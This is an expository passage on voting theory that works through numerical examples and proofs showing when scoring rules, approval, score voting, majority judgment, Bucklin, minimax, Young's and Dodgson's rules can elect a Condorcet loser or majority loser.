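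The Borda count never elects a majority loser, but it sometimes rejects a majority's favourite. If three voters rank A > B > L and two rank B > L > A, B wins by 7 points to 6, although 60% of the voters rank A first. Kondratev and Nesterov give the share of first places above which a candidate is certain to win under a scoring rule. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, that share is 1/(2 − s). With three candidates, it is one half for plurality and, as Borda had found, two thirds for the Borda count. Under anti-plurality it is 100%, so no majority short of unanimity can be sure of electing its first choice.

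Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how much second choices should count. In the example, two voters rank A last and no voter ranks B last, which supporters of the Borda count can regard as a good reason to elect B. But Nurmi notes that critics consider the failure to elect a Condorcet winner the main flaw of the Borda count. In this example, the Condorcet winner even has a majority of first places.

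### Being closer to Borda does not help in every election

Among the alternatives to the Borda count, rules with s close to 1/2 elect Condorcet losers less often on average than rules with s further away. But a rule with s close to 1/2 can still elect the loser in an election where a more distant rule would not.

Doi and Nakamura compare scoring rules by the sets of profiles in which they elect a Condorcet loser. One rule dominates another if its set is a proper subset of the other's. The Borda count dominates every other scoring rule because it never elects a Condorcet loser. They prove that no other scoring rule dominates another, whatever the number of candidates. For any two different scoring rules other than Borda's, each elects a Condorcet loser in some profile where the other doesn't.

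Plurality and the rule with s = 0.4 illustrate this. In the seven-voter plurality example, three voters had L > A > B, two had A > B > L and two had B > A > L. Plurality elects L with three votes, but with s = 0.4, A has 4 points and beats L's 3. An instance of Doi and Nakamura's general construction reverses the comparison, using 37 voters:

- 15 voters: L > B > A
- 13 voters: A > B > L
- 3 voters: A > L > B
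- 3 voters: B > L > A
- 3 voters: B > A > L

L loses to both rivals 18–19. The two rules give these totals:

| | First places | Second places | Plurality | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 15 | 6 | 15 | 17.4 |
| **A** | 16 | 3 | 16 | 17.2 |
| **B** | 6 | 28 | 6 | 17.2 |

Plurality elects A, while the rule with s = 0.4, which is much closer to Borda, elects L, the Condorcet loser. L has one fewer first place than A but three more second places, which are worth 1.2 points when s is 0.4 and nothing under plurality. B gains even more from its second places but has too few first places to overtake L.

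The same is true of a rule with s = 0.499 when compared with plurality or any other unsafe rule. A small departure from equal steps makes failures rarer than a large one does, but it also creates failures that some cruder rules would have avoided. The result rules out only the claim that a rule nearer to Borda is at least as safe in every election. It does not make all these rules equally good, because it does not take into account how common each kind of profile is.

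### Incomplete ballots and modified Borda counts

The proof that the Borda count is safe assumes that every voter ranks every candidate. When there are many candidates, voters often rank only a few, so there must be a rule for scoring the rest. Nurmi shows that under several common rules, the Borda count can elect a Condorcet loser.

Under the modified Borda count, a voter who ranks j candidates gives j points to the first, j − 1 to the second and so on, and nothing to those left off the ballot. This discourages voters from listing only their favourite, because a candidate listed alone gets just one point. Nurmi's example has nine voters and seven candidates. Four voters rank L first and rank all seven candidates, while the other five consider L the worst but mark only their first choices. L wins with 28 points, one more than its closest rival, although it would lose to every rival 4–5 if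 the ballots showed all the voters' preferences.

This example depends on preferences that the ballots don't record. On the ballots as cast, L actually beats every rival, because most of its opponents never compared L with anyone except their favourite. But the modified count can also elect a candidate who loses every contest on the recorded ballots:

- 2 voters: L > A > B
- 2 voters: L > B > A
- 5 voters: A only
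- 5 voters: B only

Five ballots place A above L, four place L above A, and the five that name only B rank neither. L loses to A 4–5, and loses to B by the same score. Yet L's four supporters give it three points each, for a total of 12. A and B each get six points from L's supporters and five from their own, for a total of 11. L wins because a first place on a complete ballot is worth three times as much as a first place on a ballot with one name.

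Another method gives ranked candidates their usual Borda points and unranked ones zero. This favors voters who leave candidates out. Suppose five voters mark only L, three rank A > B > L and three rank B > A > L. L loses to both rivals 5–6. But with scores of 2, 1 and 0, L has 10 points and each rival has 9, because L's supporters gave no points for second place. If they had also ranked A and B, those two would have shared five more points, and at least one would have overtaken L.

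Nurmi finds a similar weakness in the quota Borda system, a method for filling several seats. It elects any candidate with enough first places, so a Condorcet loser can win a seat if a large enough minority ranks it first, regardless of its Borda score.

A third way of scoring incomplete ballots divides the remaining points equally among the unranked candidates. With three candidates, a ballot that names only A gives A two points and B and L half a point each. Scores then still match head-to-head votes, provided that a ballot that doesn't compare two candidates counts as half a vote for each. A candidate who loses every contest on the ballots as cast scores below the average and cannot win. Nurmi's objection that even this method can elect a Condorcet loser applies to the voters' full preferences, which incomplete ballots don't record. If two voters rank L > A > B, one ranks L > B > A, two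 mark only A and two mark only B, L wins with 8 points to A's 7 and B's 6. But if the last four voters all consider L the worst candidate, as they may, L is the Condorcet loser, losing to both A and B by four votes to three.

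## Approval, score, majority judgment and Bucklin: how wide acceptance elects the loser

A scoring rule assigns fixed points to each place on the ballot. Approval voting, score voting and majority judgment instead let voters decide how much support to give each candidate, while Bucklin voting counts lower places only if first places produce no majority. These four rules can all elect a Condorcet loser because they measure each candidate's support separately instead of comparing candidates voter by voter. A candidate can therefore win by being acceptable to many voters who prefer someone else, or by getting very high marks from a few.

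### Approval voting

Under approval voting, each voter may approve any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn (1978) count 2^m − 1 effectively different ballots with m candidates, or seven with three candidates, because approving everyone has the same effect as abstaining.

Felsenthal gives an example with 15 voters:

- 6 voters: L > A > B, approving L
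- 4 voters: A > B > L, approving A
- 1 voter: B > L > A, approving B and L
- 4 voters: B > A > L, approving B

L wins with seven approvals, against five for B and four for A. But L loses 7–8 to A and 6–9 to B in head-to-head contests. L is also a majority loser, because eight of the 15 voters rank L last. A, who has the fewest approvals, is the Condorcet winner.

This is mostly plurality's failure over again. When every voter approves one candidate, approval voting is plurality voting, and L would still have won here, by six votes to five and four, if the voter with two approvals had marked only B. When every voter approves all but one candidate, approval voting becomes inverse plurality, which can elect a mild Condorcet loser. In the earlier three-voter profile, where the Condorcet loser L is third on every ballot, the approvals would be:

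- 1 voter: A > B > L > C, approving A, B and L
- 1 voter: B > C > L > A, approving B, C and L
- 1 voter: C > A > L > B, approving C, A and L

L wins with three approvals, against two for each rival.

Whether the loser wins thus depends on where voters draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, give an exact test. They assume that voters are sincere, so anyone who approves a candidate also approves every candidate ranked higher, and that nobody approves a last choice. L does best if voters who rank L last approve only their favourite and all other voters approve L and everyone they rank above L. A rival then gains on L only from voters who rank that rival first and L last, while L gains on the rival from everyone who prefers L. L can win or tie unless the first group is larger than the second for some rival. In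 the 15-voter election, the groups number 4 and 7 for A, and 4 and 6 for B, so L can win.

By this test, approval voting has the same limit as plurality. L cannot win if more than (m − 1)/m of the voters rank it last, because some rival is then the first choice of more of those voters than there are voters who don't rank L last.

In the seven-voter plurality example, with three voters for L > A > B and two each for A > B > L and B > A > L, any of the three candidates can win under sincere approval voting. Brams and Sanver recount a 1988 dispute over such cases. Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen called the range of possible winners "indeterminacy", while Brams, Fishburn and Samuel Merrill called it "responsiveness".

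Approval voting cannot elect a Condorcet loser if each voter sorts the candidates into two groups, is indifferent within each group, and approves the better one. A voter then prefers A to L exactly when they approve A but not L. Voters who approve both or neither add equally to the two totals, so A's lead in approvals equals its head-to-head margin over L. The approval winner therefore cannot lose to anyone head-to-head, and a Condorcet loser always has the fewest approvals. Brams and Fishburn prove that, among single-ballot systems without rankings, only approval voting guarantees a Condorcet candidate under this condition. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, objected that such two-class preferences are "contrived", which matters here because a voter who ranks three candidates without ties cannot have them.

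Voters can also prevent the failure by coordinating. Under plurality, an opposed majority has to abandon all but one of its candidates, but under approval voting its members can keep their favourites and add a second name. If the four B > A > L voters in the 15-voter election also approve A, A wins with eight approvals to L's seven. If instead A's four supporters also approve B, B wins with nine. Each camp would prefer that the other compromise, and if neither does, L wins.

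A Condorcet loser L cannot keep winning if every group of voters is free to change its ballots together. The majority who prefer another candidate A to L could approve only A, giving A votes from more than half the voters and everyone else votes from less than half. Brams and Sanver show that a Condorcet winner can always win in a strong Nash equilibrium, where no group has reason to change its ballots, even when all ballots are sincere. But *The Basic Approval Voting Game* (Laslier and Sanver 2010) reports that the usual weaker kinds of equilibrium, which do not require groups to act together, do little to narrow down who will win.

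### Score voting

Under score voting, also called range voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, and the highest average wins. In an example from Felsenthal, five voters use a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 3.8 |
| **L** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 4.0 |

Four of the five voters prefer A to L, so L is both a Condorcet loser and a majority loser. L wins because Voter 4 prefers it by seven points, while the other four prefer A by a total of six points.

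With two candidates, every scoring rule elects the majority's choice, but score voting may not. On a scale from 1 to 10, one voter who rates a candidate nine points above the other outweighs eight voters who each rate the other one point higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, one voter can outweigh 99.

Score voting between two candidates becomes an ordinary majority vote if every voter gives one candidate the top score and the other the bottom score. With three candidates, a majority loser can still win even if every voter uses the whole scale. In the seven-voter plurality example, suppose everyone gives 10 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. L wins with 30 points, against 25 for A and 22 for B, although four of the seven voters rank L last. STAR voting, a variant of score voting, adds a runoff between the two candidates with the highest scores.

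### Majority judgment

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment in 2007. Voters grade each candidate in words, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. The median is the middle grade when all of a candidate's grades are listed in order. If candidates share the highest median, a further comparison of their grades breaks the tie.

Three voters are enough to elect a Condorcet loser on a scale of Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor and Reject:

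| | A | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | Excellent | Reject | Good |
| **Voter 2** | Reject | Excellent | Good |
| **Voter 3** | Fair | Poor | Reject |
| **Median** | Fair | Poor | Good |

L has the highest median, but Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to L, and Voters 2 and 3 prefer B to L. L wins because Voters 1 and 2, who disagree strongly about A and B, both find L an acceptable second choice.

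Majority judgment can also elect a majority loser. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, has 101 voters grade two candidates out of 20:

| | A | L |
|---|---|---|
| **50 voters** | 20 | 11 |
| **50 voters** | 9 | 0 |
| **1 voter** | 9 | 10 |
| **Median** | 9 | 10 |

L wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A by nine points each and the remaining voter prefers L by one. Score voting would elect A, with an average of 14.4 to L's 5.5. Majority judgment cannot fail against a larger majority than this, because if all the voters graded A above L, A would have the higher median.

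Laslier explains such results by noting that the candidate with the best median is the one who can satisfy some half of the electorate to the highest level, however the other half feels. This can matter even when opinion is spread smoothly. Suppose 49% of voters are spread evenly over the left half of a line from 0 to 1 and 51% over the right half, and all grade candidates by how close they are. Candidate A, at the median voter's position of about 0.51, is within 0.250 of half the voters. Candidate L, at 0.755, is within 0.245 of half the voters, nearly all on the right. L therefore has the higher median grade, although A would beat L head-to-head by about 62.5% to 37.5%. The average distance from the voters is 0.25 for A and 0.31 for L, so score voting would elect A if scores fell in proportion to distance.

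In *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, Balinski rejected Laslier's account as "a very strange description" of majority judgment and its supposed paradoxes. But the arithmetic of the 101-voter example is not in doubt, so the disagreement is over whether such an outcome is a fault.

### Bucklin voting

In Bucklin voting, voters rank the candidates. The count starts with first places and adds second places, then third places and so on, until at least one candidate has the support of more than half the voters. In the usual version, described in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), the candidate with the highest total at that point wins. Each round is like an approval election in which everyone approves the same number of candidates.

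Take eight voters:

- 3 voters: A > L > B
- 3 voters: B > L > A
- 1 voter: A > B > L
- 1 voter: B > A > L

A and B have four first places each, one short of a majority, so Bucklin adds second places. L then has six votes and each rival has five, so L wins with no first places. L loses to each rival 3–5 head-to-head.

All three candidates pass the halfway mark in the second round, and L wins only because its total is the highest. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) uses a version in which every candidate who reaches a majority in the deciding round is a winner. Here that would produce a three-way tie, which still counts as a failure. With four candidates, L can win outright under both versions:

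- 2 voters: A > L > B > C
- 2 voters: B > L > C > A
- 2 voters: C > L > A > B
- 1 voter: A > B > C > L
- 1 voter: B > C > A > L
- 1 voter: C > A > B > L

Each rival has three first-place votes. After the second round L has six votes and each rival has four, so only L has a majority of the nine voters. L still loses to every rival 4–5, because the three voters who rank L last and two others who rank that rival first all prefer the rival.

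Bucklin can never elect a majority loser, however, as Electowiki's *Majority loser criterion* also notes. The proof is short:

1. Suppose more than half the voters rank L last among m candidates. All of these voters place every rival somewhere in the top m − 1 places.
2. Every rival therefore has a majority by round m − 1 at the latest, and the count stops then or earlier.
3. Fewer than half the voters place L in the top m − 1 places, so L has no majority when the count stops. The winner does have one, so the winner is not L.

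Bucklin thus fails only the Condorcet loser criterion. Laslier points out that majority judgment works like Bucklin with grades in place of ranks, but it fails both criteria because voters can give their least favourite candidate any grade, whereas the last rank is the same on every ballot. In the 101-voter example, half the electorate gave L an 11, which was the lower of their two grades but still above A's median. If a majority gave L the lowest grade on the scale and every rival a higher one, L would lose under majority judgment too, by the same argument as for Bucklin.

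The protection against majority losers depends on complete ballots. Laslier recounts that several American states and cities used versions of Bucklin between about 1910 and 1930, and that many voters named only one candidate. Some places required voters to rank at least two or three. If every voter names only a favourite and nobody reaches a majority, electing the candidate with the most votes amounts to plurality, which can elect a candidate whom most voters consider the worst.

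### Should strength of preference count?

Some of these failures cannot be detected from the ballots. In the 15-voter approval election, the four voters who marked only A could have ranked A > L > B instead of A > B > L, and the four who marked only B could have ranked B > L > A. L would then beat A 11–4 and B 10–5 and would be the Condorcet winner. The approvals would be the same, so no rule that uses only approval ballots could distinguish the two electorates. If an approved candidate counts as preferred to an unapproved one, and no other comparison counts, the approval winner never loses a head-to-head contest. Score voting is harder to defend this way, because a voter who gives two candidates different scores shows which one they prefer.

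Brams and Sanver argue that voters' judgments of who is acceptable should take precedence over criteria based on rankings. A ranking does not distinguish a voter who accepts only their first choice from one who accepts everyone except their last choice. Even last place is relative, since a voter who would be happy with any of three candidates must still rank one last.

Defenders of score voting go further and want the strength of each preference to count. Laslier, though a critic of majority judgment, accepts this as a good argument against simple majority rule when 51% of voters slightly prefer one candidate and 49% strongly prefer the other. Suppose that, among 100 voters scoring out of 10, 51 give A a 6 and L a 5, while 49 give A a 0 and L a 10. L averages 7.45 and A only 3.06, so score voting elects L. Majority judgment elects A, whose median is 6 to L's 5. The median does not measure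 how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, so this argument supports score voting but not majority judgment.

A different argument covers both. Take three voters and two candidates, with grades running from Excellent through Very good, Good, Fair and Poor to Reject:

| | A | L |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | Very good | Good |
| **Voter 2** | Fair | Poor |
| **Voter 3** | Reject | Excellent |

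Two of the three voters prefer A. But from best to worst, L's grades are Excellent, Good and Poor, and A's are Very good, Fair and Reject, so L is one grade better at every position. Supporters of graded voting can argue that L was rated better and that majority rule gives the wrong answer. The failure extends beyond means and medians, because any rule that depends only on each candidate's list of grades, and favours a list that is better at every position, must elect L here and so violates both loser criteria.

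Majoritarians answer that a vote between two candidates should go to the one more people prefer. Felsenthal considers electing the Condorcet winner the weakest extension of that principle to larger fields, and he holds that any acceptable rule should do so. In a comparison of 17 procedures, he marks four of approval voting's failures as especially intolerable, more than for any other procedure, and three each for score voting and majority judgment. On this view, L's better list of grades is irrelevant, because it doesn't show that two of the three voters would be worse off with L than with A.

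There is also the practical objection that voters can easily exaggerate how strong their preferences are. In the example with 51 and 49 voters, the majority can give A a 10 and L a 0, so that A wins by 510 points to 490. The minority has already used the whole scale and cannot respond. Score voting therefore protects a strongly opposed minority only if the majority reports its mild preferences honestly. Followers of Condorcet can add that an outcome should not depend on that honesty.

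Anyone defending the election of a Condorcet loser by score voting must assume that different voters mean the same thing by a 7, that a step from 5 to 6 matters as much as one from 9 to 10, and that most voters are honest. Defending majority judgment requires assuming that voters understand the grades in the same way, but not that the steps between grades are equal. Laslier notes that even this shared meaning can seem "dubious and unverifiable". Defending approval voting requires assuming that voters draw the line of acceptability in comparable places. Majoritarians need none of these assumptions, but they must hold that a slight preference should count as much as a strong one, either because nobody can compare the two reliably or because equal citizens should have equal votes.

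## Minimax, Young and Dodgson: how a cycle among the rivals helps the loser

Condorcet-consistent rules are a natural choice for people who believe that majorities should decide. But when there is no Condorcet winner, some of these rules can elect a Condorcet loser or even a majority loser.

Minimax, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule all elect the candidate who comes closest to being a Condorcet winner, but they measure closeness in different ways. A candidate L who loses every contest by one vote can still be the closest by these measures if L's rivals beat one another by large margins in a cycle.

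### Three ways to measure closeness

Minimax uses only the tournament matrix. A candidate's score is the number of votes it gets in its worst contest, and the highest score wins. With complete ballots, this elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. The score also measures how much extra support a candidate needs to become the Condorcet winner. If its worst defeat is by d votes, it needs d + 1 new voters who rank it first.

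Young's rule, which H. Peyton Young published in 1977, removes voters instead of adding them. A candidate's Young score is the smallest number of voters who must leave before it has no defeats, and the lowest score wins. Ties in the remaining contests don't count against the candidate. The scores can be awkward to find because each ballot affects every contest. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, give an example with six voters:

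- 2 voters: A > B > C > D
- 1 voter: A > B > D > C
- 1 voter: C > A > D > B
- 1 voter: D > B > A > C
- 1 voter: D > B > C > A

B's only defeat is by 2–4 to A, so at least two voters who prefer A must leave. If the first two leave, B ties with A but loses 1–3 to D. If one of those two and the C > A > D > B voter leave instead, B ties with both A and D and beats C, so B's Young score is 2.

Under Dodgson's rule, a candidate's score is the smallest number of swaps that would make it the Condorcet winner, and the lowest score wins. Each swap exchanges two neighbouring candidates on one ballot, which moves one vote from one to the other in their head-to-head contest. If there are only two voters and both rank A > B > L, A needs no swaps. B must pass A on both ballots, which takes two swaps, and L must pass both rivals on both ballots, which takes four.

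Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, gave the cycle its modern name in 1876, according to McLean (2019) in *Voting*. Caragiannis and colleagues credit Dodgson with defining the rule in a pamphlet that year, but Brandt, in *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule*, doubts that Dodgson meant to propose it. Dodgson does count swaps in the pamphlet, but he concludes that a persistent cycle should lead to "no election".

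Minimax and Dodgson's rule both agree with Condorcet when there are three candidates. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) quotes his solution for a three-candidate cycle, which was to keep the two largest majorities and set the smallest aside. His plan for four or more candidates was too vague to settle what should happen. These rules can elect losers only when there are at least four candidates.

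### How L wins with nine voters

Take nine voters and four candidates:

- 2 voters: A > B > C > L
- 2 voters: B > C > A > L
- 1 voter: C > A > B > L
- 1 voter: L > A > B > C
- 1 voter: L > B > C > A
- 2 voters: L > C > A > B

The first five voters rank L last, so L is a majority loser. The tournament matrix shows how each candidate does:

| | above A | above B | above C | above L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
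| **A** | – | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| **B** | 3 | – | 6 | 5 |
| **C** | 6 | 3 | – | 5 |
| **L** | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |

L loses every contest 4–5. Each rival wins two contests and loses one, but that one defeat is by 3–6, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The distances from being a Condorcet winner are as follows:

| | Worst contest | Voters to add | Voters to remove | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 4–5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
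| **Each rival** | 3–6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Minimax elects L because L gets four votes in its worst contest, while each rival gets only three in its own. The rule ignores the number of defeats, which is three for L and one for each rival. Young's rule also elects L. If one of the five voters who rank L last leaves, L ties 4–4 with all three rivals, whereas a rival needs three voters to leave before it ties the one contest it loses. Dodgson's rule does not elect L here, because each swap helps L against only one rival. L therefore needs at least three swaps, one for each defeat, while A, B and C need two each and tie for victory.

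If any one of the three rivals withdrew, the cycle would disappear and L would lose. Without C, for example, A beats both B and L and is the Condorcet winner. L also gains from a divided opposition under plurality, but under minimax and Young's rule, whether L wins can also depend on how L's own supporters rank the rivals, which makes no difference under plurality.

Suppose L's four supporters all held the ranking L > A > B > C. If they voted sincerely, A would beat B 7–2, C 6–3 and L 5–4, and every Condorcet-consistent rule would elect A. But if one of the four voted L > B > C > A and two voted L > C > A > B, this would produce the nine-voter profile and L would win. L's supporters can therefore create the cycle by misreporting their lower choices, though they would need to coordinate and to know fairly precisely how the others will vote.

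A mild Condorcet loser can also win under minimax. In the next profile L is never last:

- 2 voters: A > B > L > C
- 1 voter: L > A > B > C
- 2 voters: B > C > L > A
- 1 voter: B > L > C > A
- 3 voters: C > A > L > B

L again loses every contest 4–5, and the rivals again beat one another 6–3 in a cycle, so minimax elects L. Under Young's rule, each of the four candidates needs three voters to leave, so they all tie, which still counts as a failure. No single departure can reduce all of L's defeats, because no voter ranks L below all three rivals.

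Defenders of minimax can point out that whoever wins the nine-voter election, a majority would prefer another candidate. Five voters would rather have A than L, but six would rather have C than A. On this view, L should win because it has the smallest majority against it. The weakness of this argument is that the same five voters prefer all three rivals to L, so electing any of the rivals would satisfy them. Brandt quotes Peter Fishburn, who compared voting rules of this type in 1977, in support of the principle that if every member of a group of candidates beats everyone outside it, the winner should come from the group. Fishburn found it hard to imagine an objection to this principle that would not also apply to electing a Condorcet winner. Some Condorcet-consistent rules, such as ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, follow the principle and so never elect a Condorcet loser.

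### Why minimax needs four candidates and nine voters

With three candidates, as explained earlier, a Condorcet-consistent rule can elect a Condorcet loser only if there is a pairwise tie. Minimax does not elect one even then. If A and B both beat L and tie with each other, each of them gets at least half the votes in every contest, while L gets less than half.

With four candidates, L can win outright only if there are at least nine voters. The proof counts how strong a cycle can be:

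1. L wins outright only if each rival has a lower minimax score than L. Every rival beats L, so each must owe its low score to a defeat by another rival.
2. If A, B and C each lose to one of the other two, they form a cycle. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
3. A single ballot can agree with at most two of these three majorities, because a ranking cannot run in a circle. With n voters, the three winning totals therefore add up to at most 2n.
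4. If n is odd, write it as 2k + 1. L's score is at most k, so each rival's is at most k − 1, and each winning total in the cycle is at least k + 2. Hence 3(k + 2) ≤ 2(2k + 1), which means that k is at least 4 and n at least 9.
5. If n is even, write it as 2k. L's score is at most k − 1 and each rival's at most k − 2, so each winning total is again at least k + 2. Now 3(k + 2) ≤ 4k, so k is at least 6 and n at least 12.

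The nine-voter profile is thus as small as possible. Ten voters cannot produce an outright win for L, but any larger number can. One way to construct such a profile is to divide the voters as equally as possible among the orders A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then add L at the top of just under half of the ballots and at the bottom of the rest. Felsenthal demonstrates the failure with 11 voters.

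If a tie for first place counts as a win, minimax can elect a majority loser with three voters. Their ballots could be A > B > C > L, B > C > A > L and L > C > A > B. Every candidate then gets one vote in its worst pairwise contest, so all four tie, although two of the three voters rank L last.

More candidates allow a longer cycle with larger majorities, so fewer voters are needed for an outright win. With five candidates the minimum is seven voters, and with six it is five. In the five-voter case, the voters rank the rivals in the cyclic order A, B, C, D, E, each starting with a different rival. Two voters put L first and the other three put L last. L gets two votes in every contest, but each rival loses one contest 1–4. Adding more candidates cannot reduce the minimum below five voters. With four voters or fewer, L's score is at most 1, so each rival would have to lose to another rival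 unanimously. Those unanimous preferences would form a cycle, which no voter's ranking can contain.

### How large a majority minimax and Young's rule can overrule

In the nine-voter profile, 56% of the voters rank L last. Kondratev and Nesterov prove that both minimax and Young's rule can elect a candidate whom a much larger majority ranks last. With m candidates, a group can be sure of blocking the candidate it ranks last only if it contains more than (m − 2)/(m − 1) of the voters. That threshold is two thirds with four candidates and three quarters with five. Plurality has the same thresholds with one fewer candidate.

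With m candidates and n voters, minimax cannot elect L if more than (m − 2)/(m − 1) of the voters rank L last. Fewer than n/(m − 1) voters then prefer L to any given rival, so L's minimax score is below n/(m − 1). If L is crossed off every ballot, the m − 1 rivals share n first places, so at least one of them, say A, has n/(m − 1) or more. A gets at least that many votes against each of the other rivals, and everyone who ranks L last prefers A to L, so A's score is higher than L's.

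Comparing the same two groups shows that Young's rule doesn't elect L either. Let s be the number of voters who don't rank L last and f the number who put A above all the other rivals, so that f is greater than s. L loses in any electorate of more than 2s voters, so at least n − 2s voters must leave before L is undefeated. A is undefeated in any electorate of 2f voters that includes those f, so at most n − 2f must leave, which is fewer. If 2f is more than n, A is already the Condorcet winner and nobody needs to leave.

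Large cyclic elections show that no lower threshold would do. Arrange the rivals in a circle and let t voters start at each of them, which makes (m − 1)t voters. Each rival then loses to the one before it in the circle, with only t votes in its favour. Put L first on t + 1 of the ballots and last on all the others. L gets t + 1 votes in every contest, one more than any rival gets in its worst. With about a hundred voters the results are:

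| Candidates | L's votes in every contest | Each rival's worst contest | Voters ranking L last | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 | 33 | 65 of 99 (65.7%) | 66.7% |
| 5 | 26 | 25 | 74 of 100 (74.0%) | 75% |
| 6 | 21 | 20 | 79 of 100 (79.0%) | 80% |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | 87 of 99 (87.9%) | 88.9% |

Young's rule also elects L in all these elections. With four candidates, L needs 31 of its opponents removed to tie every rival 34–34, while a rival that loses 33–66 needs at least 33 voters removed.

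As under plurality, the threshold approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows, and these are worst cases. They require the voters as a whole, including L's supporters, to be divided almost evenly around a cycle of rivals, so that every rival loses heavily to another. Disagreement among L's opponents alone is not enough. With four candidates, L also needs more than a third of the votes against every rival to win outright, because the three majorities in a cycle cannot all exceed two thirds.

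### Dodgson's rule needs a stronger cycle

Because Dodgson's rule charges L for each defeat, narrow losses to three rivals cost L at least three swaps. L wins outright only if every rival needs at least four. This happens with 21 voters:

- 4 voters: A > B > C > L
- 4 voters: B > C > A > L
- 3 voters: C > A > B > L
- 3 voters: L > A > B > C
- 3 voters: L > B > C > A
- 4 voters: L > C > A > B

L loses every contest 10–11, and 11 of the 21 voters rank it last. Moving L from last to first on one of those ballots takes three swaps and turns all three defeats into 11–10 wins. The rivals beat one another 14–7 in a cycle. A has only seven votes against C and needs 11, so it must pass C on four ballots, which takes four swaps. B and C each need four swaps for the same reason. Because L needs the fewest swaps, Dodgson's rule elects it even though it is a majority loser.

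Brandt shows that tripling every group of voters can change the winner under Dodgson's rule, even though the proportions stay the same. The new winner can be a majority loser. For example, 24 voters might be split equally among the three cyclic orders of A, B and C, with L first on 11 ballots and last on 13. A Condorcet winner needs 13 votes in every contest. L has 11 in each of its three contests and needs six swaps, while each rival has eight in its worst contest and needs five, so L loses. With three times as many voters in every group, a Condorcet winner needs 37 votes in every contest. L now has 33 in each and needs 12 swaps, while each rival has 24 in its worst contest and needs 13, so L wins. Turning a tie into a win takes one extra vote per contest, which requires three swaps for L and only one for a rival, but this disadvantage matters less in a large electorate.

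A theorem by Kondratev and Nesterov implies that in large cyclic elections of this kind with four candidates, L can win under Dodgson's rule if fewer than five ninths of the voters (about 55.6%) rank it last. They also prove that the rule never elects L if more than three quarters rank it last, but they leave open the exact threshold between these two figures. In elections like those in the table above, however, Dodgson's rule protects the majority much better than minimax does.

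### Conflicting accounts of Dodgson's rule

The 21-voter profile shows that Dodgson's rule can elect a majority loser. Felsenthal, in a 2010 comparison of voting rules, recognizes that the rule can elect a Condorcet loser but wrongly classifies it as never electing a majority loser. Hannu Nurmi had already published a counterexample in a 2004 article. In this 29-voter election, which Brandt reproduces, Dodgson's rule elects a candidate whom 15 voters rank last.

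Felsenthal later corrected the verdict. Felsenthal and Nurmi (2018), in *Voting Procedures for Electing a Single Candidate*, state that the rule can elect a majority loser and give an example with 31 voters:

- 10 voters: A > B > C > L
- 6 voters: C > A > B > L
- 5 voters: L > C > A > B
- 10 voters: L > B > C > A

L loses each contest 15–16 and needs three swaps, while C needs five and A and B need six each. L therefore wins, although 16 of the 31 voters rank it last.

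A recount shows that two other claims in the 2018 book are wrong. The first concerns an example of a Condorcet loser winning under Dodgson's rule, which the book repeats from Felsenthal's 2010 paper and credits to Fishburn. The example has seven voters and eight candidates. One voter ranks A > B > C > D > L > E > F > G, and the other six rotate the seven rivals while keeping L in fifth place. L loses 3–4 to every rival. According to both works, L needs only four swaps, because it can move from fifth place to first on a single ballot, while each rival needs at least six.

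But those four swaps take L past only four rivals, and L still loses 3–4 to the other three. Each swap gains L one vote against one rival, so L needs at least seven swaps to reverse its seven defeats. Seven are enough, but each rival needs only six. A, for example, must gain three votes against G, two against F and one against E, and each swap can gain one of these votes. The seven rivals therefore tie for first place and L loses.

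Contrary to the second claim, Felsenthal's 11-voter example for minimax does not work for Dodgson's rule. L loses to all three rivals 5–6 and so needs three swaps to become the Condorcet winner, but two of the rivals need only two.

Dodgson scores are easy to get wrong because the smallest set of swaps may be hard to find. Caragiannis and colleagues recount that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that identifying the winner is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large election. The difficulty comes mainly from having many candidates. In the four-candidate examples here, counting missing votes gives the exact scores, because each rival can gain the votes it lacks by passing a neighbour.

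The errors do not affect the conclusion that Dodgson's rule fails both loser criteria. The mistaken 2010 verdict also did not lead Felsenthal to recommend the rule. Felsenthal had already rejected it because moving a winning candidate higher on some ballots can make that candidate lose.

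## Runoffs and eliminations: the protection of a final duel and its gaps

Minimax and Young's rule can elect L because they do not require the winner to beat anyone. Several widely used rules require the winner to beat another candidate in a final head-to-head contest.

Such a rule cannot elect a Condorcet loser. Suppose L wins a final against A in which every voter supports whichever of the two they rank higher. Then L either beat A or tied with A and won a coin toss, so L is not a Condorcet loser, which would lose to every rival. It follows that the rule never elects a majority loser either.

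The proof assumes that the rule skips the final only when its result is certain, that every voter has a say in the final, and that the voters and their preferences stay the same throughout. Real elections can break all of these assumptions.

### Rules that end in a duel

In the two-round system, which France uses to elect its president, each voter names one candidate, and the top two meet in a runoff unless someone wins more than half the votes in the first round. A first-round winner cannot be a Condorcet loser, because more than half the voters would also support that candidate against any single opponent. The contingent vote gets the same result from one ranked ballot. It keeps the two candidates with the most first places and counts every ballot for whichever of them it ranks higher.

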